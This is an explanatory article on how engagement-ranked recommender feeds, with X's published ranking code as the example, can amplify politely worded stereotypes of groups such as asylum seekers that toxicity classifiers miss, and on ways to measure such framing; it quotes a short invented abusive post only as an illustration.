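# How recommender systems can amplify stereotyped framings without toxic language, and how to measure it

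## What recommenders do and what counts as a stereotyped framing

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos, books, job adverts or search results. Social media feeds and the suggestion rows on streaming services and shopping sites run on such systems. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so in practice the user sees only the few dozen that the software picks at a time.

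A recommender's feed can give people a more stereotyped picture of a social group than they would otherwise see, even if it contains no slurs, insults or threats. Platforms and researchers commonly screen text with a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate that the text is rude, abusive or hateful. A politely worded stereotype can pass this screening. It is even harder to tell whether the recommender caused the more stereotyped picture, because even without any ranking, people would write stereotyped posts and choose to read them.

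### How a feed comes together

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers the posts it could show them, called the candidate pool. X (2026) describes two main sources for this pool. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everybody else's posts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users or items. It condenses the user's past activity into an embedding and retrieves the posts whose embeddings match it best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. The walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the pool at a few thousand posts in the code X released in August 2026.

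Next the system gives each post a score that determines its rank. A neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it, report it or mute its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. These weights apply to predictions about one viewer, so the formula gives a post no fixed bonus for likes it already has. The weights also change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* put the weight of a like at about 0.7 in early December. X says it has removed every hand-written feature for judging relevance and now relies on the network, which learns from users' engagement histories. Anything the network has learned about posts on a particular social group presumably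 came from those histories.

The system then adjusts the scores. Further posts by the same author lose part of their score, with the second keeping 62.5%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, and a diversity step lowers the scores of posts that closely resemble other candidates. The system selects 50 posts, checks them against X's visibility rules, and shows 35. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers use "exposure" to mean what appears on the screen, whether or not the user interacts with it.

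The platform then logs whether and how the user reacts. These recorded actions, such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time, are called engagement. On X, recent activity is an input to the next round of retrieval and scoring, so the next feed can change before any model is retrained. Platforms also train later versions of their models on such logs. X's May 2026 description does not cover retraining, but *Influencers, ideology and impact*, a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes the general cycle. In this feedback loop, the system learns from signals in users' behaviour and shows similar material more often, and users' responses to that material become new signals.

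The published code is extensive but limited as evidence. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release covers the central ranking code and the filters for posts that may break X's rules. But the trained model that X supplied in May was a miniature one, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questions how much clarity partial code can bring while the role of the Grok model stays unclear. The code shows that the system multiplies the probability of a reply by 5, but not which posts the live model rates as likely to get replies, which is what matters for stereotypes.

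### Three posts about a hotel

A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group share a fixed trait, role or tendency, which people apply to individuals because they belong to the group. It need not be hostile, as with the belief that Asian students are good at mathematics. Framing is the choice of what to show the reader and what to leave out. Two accounts of one event can frame it differently even if every statement in both is true. A stereotyped framing ties a social group to a fixed trait, role or threat through word choice, emphasis, image or context, and it can do so without stating the stereotype.

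Suppose a town council votes to house 200 asylum seekers in a disused hotel. One resident posts a neutral report:

> The council voted 14 to 9 last night to house 200 asylum seekers in the old Harbour Hotel from March. The lease is for two years.

Another is polite, and stereotypes:

> 200 asylum seekers are moving into the Harbour Hotel, four minutes from the primary school. I wish them well. Parents may want to start planning a different walk home, and I hope someone has asked the police about evening patrols.

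Somebody else is openly abusive:

> The council is giving the Harbour Hotel to 200 rats. These migrants are violent criminals, every one of them. Get them out.

Everything in the polite post could be true, but its advice about the walk home only makes sense if the reader assumes that asylum seekers are a danger to children. The same advice would be baffling if the hotel housed 200 student nurses. This comparison is a rough test, and a defender of the post could reply that residents know roughly who student nurses are but know nothing about the newcomers, and that a parent may reasonably worry about any large group of unknown adults near a school. That reply is fair as a defense of one parent, and it is also a good part of why platforms leave such posts alone.

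Platforms' rules mostly target attacks, and the polite post doesn't attack anyone. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans the abusive post both for comparing people to animals and for calling them violent criminals. It also bans "harmful stereotypes", but defines these as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude a group. The policy protects migrants only from the most severe class of attack, and it expressly allows criticism of immigration policy. Posts far ruder than the one about the school run can stay up. The Intercept (2025) reported that Meta's own examples of permitted speech included a comparison of migrants to vomit.

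Other platforms draw the line elsewhere, though the polite post still mostly falls on the permitted side. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* bars stereotypes that incite or promote hatred, including videos that treat them as factual. X has the most relevant wording. As quoted in Online Hate Prevention Institute's *X does not enforce its policy on hate-speech*, it prohibits "fearful stereotypes", among them the assertion that members of a protected group are likelier to do dangerous or illegal things. The author of the polite post asserts no such thing and leaves readers to infer it. (The institute's complaint is that X enforces the rule poorly even against people who do assert it.)

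TikTok is the exception. TikTok (2024) listed immigration status among its protected attributes and undertook not to recommend content containing negative stereotypes. This rule limits what the recommender may promote, and it covers more than a rule about removal. TikTok has since revised its guidelines. One version took effect in September 2025, and Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of changes to the text, recorded TikTok's notice that another would replace it on 24 September 2026. Meta is stricter about adverts than about ordinary posts. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the advertising version of the rule, forbids adverts from claiming that people are threats to safety or health. A company can therefore write a rule against threat framing, but applied to ordinary posts, such a rule would also catch many residents' complaints about planning decisions.

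### Portrayal, targeting and visibility

Recommenders can raise three problems involving stereotypes, which are often discussed as one but need different evidence. In the hotel town, the posts residents see about asylum seekers may mostly present them as a threat. Asylum seekers may get adverts for cleaning jobs while other users with the same qualifications get adverts for office jobs. And if an asylum seeker makes videos, the system may show her cooking to thousands of people but her comments on the council vote to hardly anyone. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand et al., 2021), a survey of research on search and recommendation, groups the people affected in the same way: subjects, whom the items are about; consumers, who receive the items; and providers, who make them.

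The best-known case of stereotyped portrayal is image search for "CEO", which over-represents white men in many systems. The women missing from the page lose nothing material directly, but the person searching gets a false impression of who runs companies. The harmed group may not appear in the results at all. The survey describes a search page with a row of celebrity photographs labeled "Famous Cherokee Indians", though most of the celebrities had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. This did little harm to the celebrities, but it misrepresented the Cherokee nation, which had neither made the images nor appeared in most of them.

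When a recommender selects content according to a stereotype of the user's group, each item can be unobjectionable on its own. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a recommender that includes science toys in lists for boys but not in lists for girls. Nothing in an advert for a microscope is stereotyped, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two lists. eSafety warns that social media may similarly show girls more content about appearance and boys more aggressive or hyper-masculine content. Its guide gives no data for this, so the warning is best read as a regulator's concern.

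Recommenders affect which creators get seen and what they are seen as. A system may, for instance, systematically underestimate how much users would like books by minority authors. Some of the transparency measures that platforms offer address only this problem. According to Social Media Today, a tool that X released alongside its August code shows people the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. Creators who suspect suppression could use the tool, but it would not help anyone find out how asylum seekers are portrayed in other people's feeds.

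These problems can make each other worse. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that if a hiring tool under-exposes candidates from racial minorities, recruiters may come to think such candidates are rarer than they are. The problems still have to be measured separately, because an audit showing that women's books get less exposure does not measure how those books portray women.

Researchers also distinguish representational harm, which concerns how a group is depicted, from allocative harm, which concerns who gets what (Ekstrand and colleagues call it distributional). Stereotyped portrayal is representational. Burying a creator's work is mainly allocative, because places in a ranking are scarce. Steering users by group can cause either or both: the job adverts allocate opportunities, while the toy lists do that and also teach children what roles girls are expected to fill. Engineers use "representation"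 in a different sense, for the embeddings inside the system. Those can have a stereotyped component, which may produce either kind of harm, but other parts of the system may compensate for it, so a skewed embedding is a reason to check the feed itself.

### Harm in the whole feed

A feed can stereotype a group without including any post like the polite one about the school run. Suppose that in the months after the hotel opens, residents and local papers publish 200 posts that mention asylum seekers. Twenty are accurate reports of arrests, and the rest are about things like football, housing costs, a language class and a burst pipe. One resident's feed shows her ten of the 200 posts, and eight of those are arrest reports. An editor could defend each report, but the feed as a whole portrays asylum seekers mostly as people who get arrested.

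The survey's term for this is unfair result set composition. A moderator can't fix it by removing an item, because no single item is at fault. Balancing the feed on another day or for another reader doesn't help much either. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a system may treat providers fairly over time by rotating which ones it ranks at the top, whereas fair depiction of subjects may require every list to be diverse, since each person sees an individual list. They add that even accurate information about people can interfere with a reader's judgement if it is unnecessary and connects with a negative stereotype the reader already holds. A suspect's immigration status in a report of a bicycle theft might be an example.

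X's network scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps the scores stable and lets the system reuse them for a few minutes. At that step, the eighth arrest report gets the same score it would have got as the first. The later corrections do compare posts, and the diversity step might lower some of the eight if their embeddings are close enough. But the author penalty doesn't apply when eight different accounts posted them, and neither correction, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes them, measures how the selection as a whole portrays a social group.

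### Amplified compared with what

A recommender amplifies content when it gives that content more exposure than the content would get under some baseline, which the person making the claim chooses. Whether the recommender amplified the arrest reports depends on that choice.

Compared with the 200 posts she could have seen, the amplification is large, because arrest reports were a tenth of those posts and four fifths of her feed. But suppose she follows two accounts that post little except police news, and a newest-first feed of the accounts she follows would have shown her seven arrest reports in ten posts. Compared with that feed, ranking added one arrest report. The baseline could also be the posts she opens. If nine of the last ten she opened about asylum seekers were arrest reports, her feed had a slightly smaller share of arrest reports than the baseline.

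These comparisons are all reasonable, but they answer different questions, and each has a weakness. Comparing the feed with the candidate pool shows how the recommender selects from what people posted, but it misses any skew introduced by the retrieval step that produced the pool. Comparing it with a newest-first feed shows the effect of ranking posts instead of ordering them by date, but a newest-first feed gives more space to people who post more often. Comparing it with the user's click history shows how the feed differs from her own taste, but that history is an imperfect record of what she wanted because she could only click on what earlier feeds had shown her.

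## Detecting stereotyped framing that toxicity scores miss

Whichever baseline a researcher picks, someone must first decide which posts count as stereotyped. Arrest reports are easy to count, but the post about the walk to school is harder because readers have to work out what it implies. Toxicity scores are fast and easy to compute, but they don't help much with a post like that.

### Why a polite stereotype gets a low score

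To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, have people label them as toxic or not, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model scores new text from 0 to 1, and its user picks a threshold, often 0.7, above which a text counts as toxic. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. A low score for the school-run post would be correct by that definition.

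A toxicity model learns which words and patterns tend to appear in training text labelled "toxic". These include insults, but also the names of groups that people often insult. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that researchers use to train and test such models, 85% of sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech", according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025). A model trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating "Muslim" or "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Perspective once scored "I am a gay man" as toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026, reviewed in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

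Toxicity classifiers can also make the opposite error and miss implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or open threats, because it contains few of the words they have learned to flag. Most tests of what classifiers miss use implicit hate speech, and much of it is nastier than the school-run post, so classifiers may well miss polite stereotypes more often than these tests suggest.

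### Five commercial services compared

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Two of the four datasets they used, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), consist largely of implicit hate speech and harmless text for comparison. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written, while SBIC contains real posts. In the table, a miss is a hateful text that the service let through, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it flagged.

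| Service | Misses, ToxiGen | Misses, SBIC | False alarms, ToxiGen | False alarms, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 25.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 42.0% | 16.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% as printed, probably about 54% | 53.4% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 75.4% | 55.0% | 1.2% | 21.8% |

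The printed OpenAI figure for ToxiGen looks like a mistake. Half of the texts are hateful, and the paper reports 70.3% accuracy and a 5.6% false alarm rate for the service, which together imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen but only 20.9% in Civil Comments, a dataset of longer, mostly explicit comments published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. Google's service missed fewer, largely because it flagged so much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

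The score can be useful even when its miss rate is high. In a random pair of one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It misses many hateful statements because their scores fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless statements. Researchers who compare average scores don't need a threshold.

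The audit also found that replacing a majority-group term with "gay" in an otherwise identical sentence raised the score by 0.24 on average. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful statements below the threshold. Two of the authors then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Counter-speech, which answers hateful remarks and often repeats them, made up 6 to 9% of each service's false alarms. Slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up 10% at OpenAI, 6% at Amazon, 4% at Microsoft and none at Google or Perspective. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure what proportion of counter-speech each service flags. Neutral sentences that merely name a group were a more common source of false alarms for most services, making up 27% of Microsoft's and 6% of Perspective's.

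The two readers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged 7 to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12 to 18%. Some of the failures in the table therefore reflect disagreement over what counts as hate.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review covers 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 18 criticise it, 83 test it against other systems, 50 use it to measure online discussion, and 90 use it to filter language models' training data or grade their output.

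Users couldn't stay on one version of the model, and Jigsaw retrained it without a public log of changes. The review cites an experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts were relabeled from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. A researcher who scored a platform's posts in two different years could thus have reported a fall in toxicity that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

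Toxicity scores are also hard to compare between languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored German tweets about Covid vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored the translations. A moderator using the same thresholds for both would remove about four times as many tweets in German as in English.

After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun such checks on new text. Hartmann and colleagues' review comes with saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, a record of how the model behaved. The most popular open replacement, Detoxify, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer "guard" models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as input along with the text. A researcher could write a policy about stereotyped framing for them, but the results would depend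 on how well the policy described such framing, and checking that would still require human judgements.

### Asking people

Human raters usually work from a codebook, which gives them definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. A good codebook breaks a vague question into smaller ones. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six raters living in Germany read TikTok comments and decided first whether each comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. The school-run post plainly refers to immigrants, but raters would probably disagree about whether it portrays them negatively, as they did about one of the study's own examples. The paper acknowledges that raters' political leanings may affect how they read such material.

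Raw agreement can overstate how reliably raters identify stereotyped posts, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each call 10% of posts stereotyped and agree on 90% of all posts. If they had labeled posts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here, that gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same values for perfect and chance agreement, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

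One way to get high agreement is to remove the difficult posts. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a test of stereotypes in language models, excluded quotations, counter-speech and ambiguous posts, then kept only items on which three native speakers all agreed. That makes sense for a test that needs clear-cut items, but a high score on such a set doesn't show that a detector can handle difficult posts like the school-run one.

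### Stereotype lists, trait scores and embeddings

Researchers can list stereotypes in advance and search for them, instead of asking raters for a general impression. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) drew on scholarship about race to list 66 stereotypes of Black, Asian and Hispanic people. For each stereotype, they wrote ten short "carrier sentences", half explicit ("They are lazy") and half implicit ("They always seem to avoid work"). They converted these sentences into embeddings and averaged them, then kept a Reddit post if its first sentence mentioning a racial group was close enough to any of the averages. About 26,000 posts passed this filter, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 3,600 of them as expressing a stereotype.

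The list makes the result easy to inspect because readers can see, and dispute, what the researchers were looking for. It can't catch a stereotype that isn't on it, although the language model at the final step can add new types to posts that reach it. The filter may also discard framing that builds up over several sentences. In the school-run post, the sentence that names asylum seekers gives only the hotel's distance from the school. The police patrols come up later, so a filter of this design might drop the post before any model had read all of it.

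Another approach, from social psychology, rates how warm and how competent a text makes a group seem. This can pick up flattering stereotypes, such as a post that presents Asian students as brilliant but cold. The post would score high on competence and low on warmth, but a toxicity classifier would not flag it. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), two trained annotators rated sociability and friendliness for warmth, and capability and assertiveness for competence, and reached a kappa of 0.79 on 300 items. They rated reasoning that language models wrote about users, so agreement on social media posts might be lower. The scales also fit some framings poorly. The school-run post implies that asylum seekers are dangerous, which is not obviously a claim about how sociable or capable they are.

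Association tests analyze a whole collection of texts. A program learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word from the words that appear near it, and the researcher measures how close the embeddings of words for a group are to those of words for a trait. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) describes an earlier version by Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), who compared the embeddings of group labels with the average embedding of words related to vermin. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which approaches 1 as their directions align. The method suits harm that builds up across a feed, because it can detect that "asylum seeker" keeps appearing near "arrested" even if every report is fair. It needs a lot of text, so it works better for comparing thousands of pooled feeds with their candidate pools than for analyzing one resident's ten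 posts. It also can't be used to judge a single post, and it misses posts that never name the group.

### Language models as raters

Current language models can follow a codebook, and on clear cases they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the Reddit study by Gunturi and colleagues, three human annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on whether a post expressed a racial stereotype, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.76 with their majority verdict. That check used only 50 posts. In *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), GPT-5.1 labeled posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It matched the human majority on whether a post asserted a stereotype for 90% of 280 items, and on what the stereotype was about 76% of the time. GPT-5.1 had initially labeled only 50 of the 280 items as free of stereotypes, so the check is a weak test of how many it misses. *Redirected,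 Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, judging other models' output, agreed with a human about as closely as two humans agreed with each other.

Implicit cases remain harder to detect. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts implicit hate speech by what a reader needs in order to recognise it. In some cases the surface meaning is enough, in others the reader must work out which group an indirect expression refers to, and in others the text leaves out the decisive context. The school-run post is closest to the last kind, because a reader has to know what people fear about asylum seekers. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), single prompts to a language model caught 42–59% of implicit hate speech, while a system of cooperating model agents caught 75%. The remaining errors included stereotypes that depend on social and political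 knowledge.

Language models also have stereotypes, which may distort the measurement. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million judgements from 19 models. When texts differed only in a first name, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to label the person aggressive if the name was associated with Black Americans, though only by about one percentage point on average. Dialect had a much larger effect. When Törnberg rewrote a sentence from standard American English into African American Vernacular English without changing its content, 18 models were more likely to label it toxic, by nine percentage points on average, and all 19 were less likely to label it professional, by 77 points.

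If a recommender shows one group of users more posts by Black authors, a biased annotator could rate those users' feeds as more toxic when only the dialect differs. Törnberg warns that the usual safeguard, comparing a small sample of labels with human labels, is unlikely to reveal such effects. A better check is to repeat his experiment by swapping names or dialect in the posts being studied and seeing whether the labels change.

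### Measuring metaphors about immigrants

Mendelsohn and Budak combine several of these methods, and their study is unusual in also connecting subtle framing with what users do. They looked for seven kinds of metaphor that liken immigrants to something non-human or to an enemy force:

- animals ("flocks")
- vermin ("infest")
- parasites ("leeches")
- water ("flood", "wave")
- physical pressure ("burden", "bursting")
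- commodities ("imports")
- war ("invasion")

Several of these are so ordinary that a newspaper might print them without a second thought.

Each tweet gets a two-part score for each kind of metaphor. For the word-level part, the language model GPT-4o picks out metaphorical expressions and assigns each to one of the seven kinds. The researchers divide the number of expressions of each kind by ln(word count + 1), so a metaphor counts for more in a short tweet. "Asylum seekers are flooding our town" has six words and one water metaphor, so its word-level score for water is 1 / ln 7, or about 0.51.

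The other part catches tweets that evoke a metaphor without using an obvious word for it. The researchers wrote 104 carrier sentences, such as "They flood in", and averaged the embeddings for each kind of metaphor. A tweet's score for this part is its cosine similarity to that average. They first tried only the word "water", but this favoured tweets about migrants crossing actual seas. If the example tweet had a similarity of 0.40, its total water score would be 0.91.

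To test the method, the two researchers recruited 617 people in the United States to label 1,600 tweets, with about eight people per tweet. The lay raters' agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.32. The researchers had reached 0.67 on a trial set of 80 tweets, but they had written the codebook. Because the raters disagreed so much, the researchers used the share who saw a metaphor in each tweet as the ground truth instead of forcing a yes-or-no label.

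In the main accuracy test, a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its raters called it that. Given one metaphorical and one non-metaphorical tweet, the method scored the metaphorical one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For tweets that at least 90% of raters called metaphorical, the figure rose to 87%. It also varied by type of metaphor, from 65% for physical pressure to 89% for water. This is good enough for comparing large groups of tweets but poor for judging a single one. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one might well do better.

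They then scored 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. Conservative authors used all seven kinds of metaphor more than liberals did, with the largest gaps for war and water. Among liberals, those further to the left used creature metaphors (animals, vermin and parasites) more than moderates did.

Tweets with creature metaphors also got more retweets, even after controlling for follower numbers, verified status, tweet length and other features. The association was strongest for liberal users, but it was small even for them. By the paper's coefficients, a one-unit rise in a creature score went with roughly 1 to 2% more retweets. With added controls for the topics that tweets raised, such as crime or health, the associations for vermin and parasites remained, but the one for animals was no longer statistically significant. Water metaphors went with fewer retweets for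 liberals and slightly more for conservatives.

Liberals gained the most from comparing immigrants to vermin, but among the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each kind of metaphor, many attacked the comparison. Some paraphrased politicians who had called immigrants an "infestation", and others complained that the authorities "cage them like animals". A few turned the metaphor on opponents, including one that called Melania Trump, herself an immigrant, a tick. Others used the metaphors straightforwardly.

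Mendelsohn and Budak make no causal claim. People may have retweeted because of the metaphor, or because of the anger that came with it, and the data contain only the number of retweets, not who made them. Retweets also don't measure what Twitter's ranking showed to whom. The study is therefore indirect evidence about amplification, but it shows that a researcher can measure one sort of polite dehumanisation across hundreds of thousands of posts. The method would still miss the school-run post, which contains no metaphor.

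### What an agreement of 0.32 does to a measure

If raters disagree at random, a study can use their labels to compare the stereotyping in two large sets of feeds, even when agreement is too low for moderating individual tweets. If 35% of people would see a metaphor in a tweet, the share among eight raters will typically be off by about 17 percentage points, so the label for that tweet is close to worthless. When the results are averaged over 1,000 such tweets, the typical error falls to about half a point.

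Averaging doesn't help when raters lean the same way. Of the 617 people who labeled the metaphor tweets, 327 described themselves as liberal and 98 as conservative. If liberals are quicker to notice a dehumanising metaphor, a more balanced panel would have produced lower scores throughout, and no number of extra tweets would correct that. Researchers can at least find out by recruiting raters from different political camps and from the group portrayed, and reporting results for each. If every camp finds more stereotyping in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, the comparison is sound even though the camps disagree about the amount. (A separate problem is that false alarms occurring equally in the feed and its baseline pull the ratio between them towards 1.)

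Raters who have trained together may agree closely because they share a habit that outsiders would reject, and a kappa of 0.8 would not reveal this. The raters' disagreement over the school-run post is arguably worth keeping in the data, because readers of the real post would disagree too. Hartmann and colleagues' review recommends that any successor to Perspective produce a score that reflects how many people agree.

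### Quotation, irony and jokes within a group

The liberal tweets about "infestation" count as metaphorical because raters following the study's codebook judge a tweet's language and ignore its author's stance. This is right for some purposes, since readers of such a tweet still see immigrants and vermin in one sentence, and the study leaves open whether condemning a metaphor spreads it. But a researcher who wants to know whether a feed endorses a stereotype would count these labels as errors.

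Rebuttals cause a similar problem. Gunturi and colleagues give the example of an Asian Reddit user who responds to the claim that all Asians look the same by telling a story from experience. They found 1,312 such counter-stories among the replies to stereotyped posts, and a detector that looks for stereotypes by topic could easily flag them. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a detector based on linguistic cues that produced many false positives and struggled with negated stereotypes.

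Irony tends to produce the opposite error, a score that is too low. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) examines 5,000 tweets to the actor Amber Heard, who had accused her former husband, Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. One user thanked her "for proving that male victims will never be taken seriously". The annotators read this as a sarcastic attack on her and on women, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.28. Perspective's average score was 0.57 for explicit misogyny, 0.49 for implicit misogyny and 0.36 for sarcastic tweets.

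In-group humour may use the same words as a hostile post, so the meaning depends on who is speaking. An asylum seeker who jokes about parents hiding their children from him is mocking the stereotype in the school-run post, but a hostile neighbour could post the same sentence in earnest. Perspective scores only the text, so it must give both posts the same score. Giving a classifier information about the speaker would help, but Hartmann and colleagues point out in their review that this means holding more personal data about people who are already vulnerable. A simpler remedy is to add a codebook question about whether the post asserts, reports, rejects or jokes about the stereotype, though raters will disagree about the jokes. Researchers can then publish the totals with and without the last three categories.

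### Images and video

Almost all of this evidence concerns written text, and even the TikTok study labeled comments, not videos. Strathern and Pfeffer's annotators looked at the pictures in tweets and watched the linked videos, but Perspective scored only the wording. It gave 0.20 to a tweet that read as a mild remark about not encouraging a daughter or sister to do what Heard did. The tweet linked to a screenshot, which the annotators took into account. Part of the gap between the annotators and Perspective may therefore come from images and videos that only the annotators saw.

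In an image post, the stereotype can lie in the pairing of picture and text. The neutral report of the council vote would convey a stereotype if its author put a photograph of hooded men at night above it. The picture and the text would each pass a separate check, so a rater or model has to judge them together. Video adds speech, captions, music and editing, and a clip may switch from quoting a stereotype to mocking it within seconds. The codebook therefore has to state whether raters judge the whole clip or only the opening moments that most viewers see before they scroll on.

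Some image measures are simpler, such as the share of women among search results for "CEO". But even this count requires someone to judge who is a woman from appearance alone. Asylum seekers have no visible marker, so a rater who identifies them by skin colour or clothing is relying on the kind of stereotype the study is trying to measure. Captions and what the people in a video say about themselves are safer evidence, though many posts have neither.

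## How ranking by predicted engagement can favour stereotyped posts

A recommender can promote stereotyped posts even if nothing in its code refers to social groups. If people react more to a stereotyped post than to a neutral one, a system that ranks by expected reactions will tend to place the stereotyped post higher. This effect is easy to calculate by hand, but evidence from real feeds is harder to find. The best studies measured hostility between political camps or the values that posts express, not stereotypes.

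### The score worked through

The usual ranking score has the same form as X's:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability that this viewer takes it)

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a repost at 2, and its model makes these predictions for one resident and the three posts about the hotel. The numbers are invented, though X's August weights had the same ten-to-one ratio between replies and likes.

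| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral report | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Polite stereotype (the school run) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Open abuse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The neutral report scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.17. The school-run post scores more than twice as much, although the resident is less likely to like it. Its higher score for reposts exactly offsets its lower score for likes, so the whole lead of 0.20 comes from replies.

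Now suppose the platform cuts a post's score by 80% if a classifier rates its wording as toxic. The abusive post drops from 0.54 to about 0.11. The other two posts contain no toxic words, so they keep their scores, and the school-run post moves up from second to first. A toxicity penalty can therefore raise the rank of a politely worded stereotype by lowering the scores of abusive posts that were above it.

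The score also doesn't depend on what the resident would say in a reply. It is 0.37 whether the 3% chance of a reply is mostly the chance that she objects to the post or mostly the chance that she agrees with it. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), argues that platforms misread angry engagement as a desire for more similar posts.

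### Where X's published weights help and hurt such a post

X released the code for its current ranking system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The working weights followed on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Some of these weights would widen the gap in the example. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, or 40 times the weight of a like, when the viewer and the author follow each other. In a small town, many of the posts a resident sees may come from mutual contacts. With a reply weight of 40 in the example, the neutral report would score 0.47 and the school-run post 1.27.

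Other weights are negative. By Mick's reading of the early December code, a predicted tap on "not interested" counts −55.72, a mute −58.8 and a report −234, against about 0.7 for a like. "Not interested" therefore weighs about 79 times as much as a like. The school-run post would lose its whole lead over the neutral report if the resident were a quarter of a percentage point more likely to tap "not interested" on it. A stereotyped post's ranking therefore depends heavily on whether people who dislike the stereotype argue with it or dismiss it.

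X has also added rules against some kinds of provocation. It labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live. Posts labeled as insulting people can't reach the "For You" feeds of users who don't follow the author. The school-run post neither asks for replies nor insults anyone, so both rules would probably miss it.

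X has written another rule but not switched it on. It would apply a 70% cut to strangers' posts that get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". Because the rule depends on how people react and not on the wording, it could catch a polite stereotype. It could also catch a flood warning that people share widely but have no reason to like.

### Engagement alone doesn't show what ranking did

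The example assumed that the stereotyped post would get more replies, and there is some indirect evidence for this. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* that in a study of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, partisan attacks got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. Tweets that likened immigrants to animals or vermin also got slightly more retweets. But researchers have also found hostile political posts that drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and none of this research compared stereotyped and neutral accounts of the same event.

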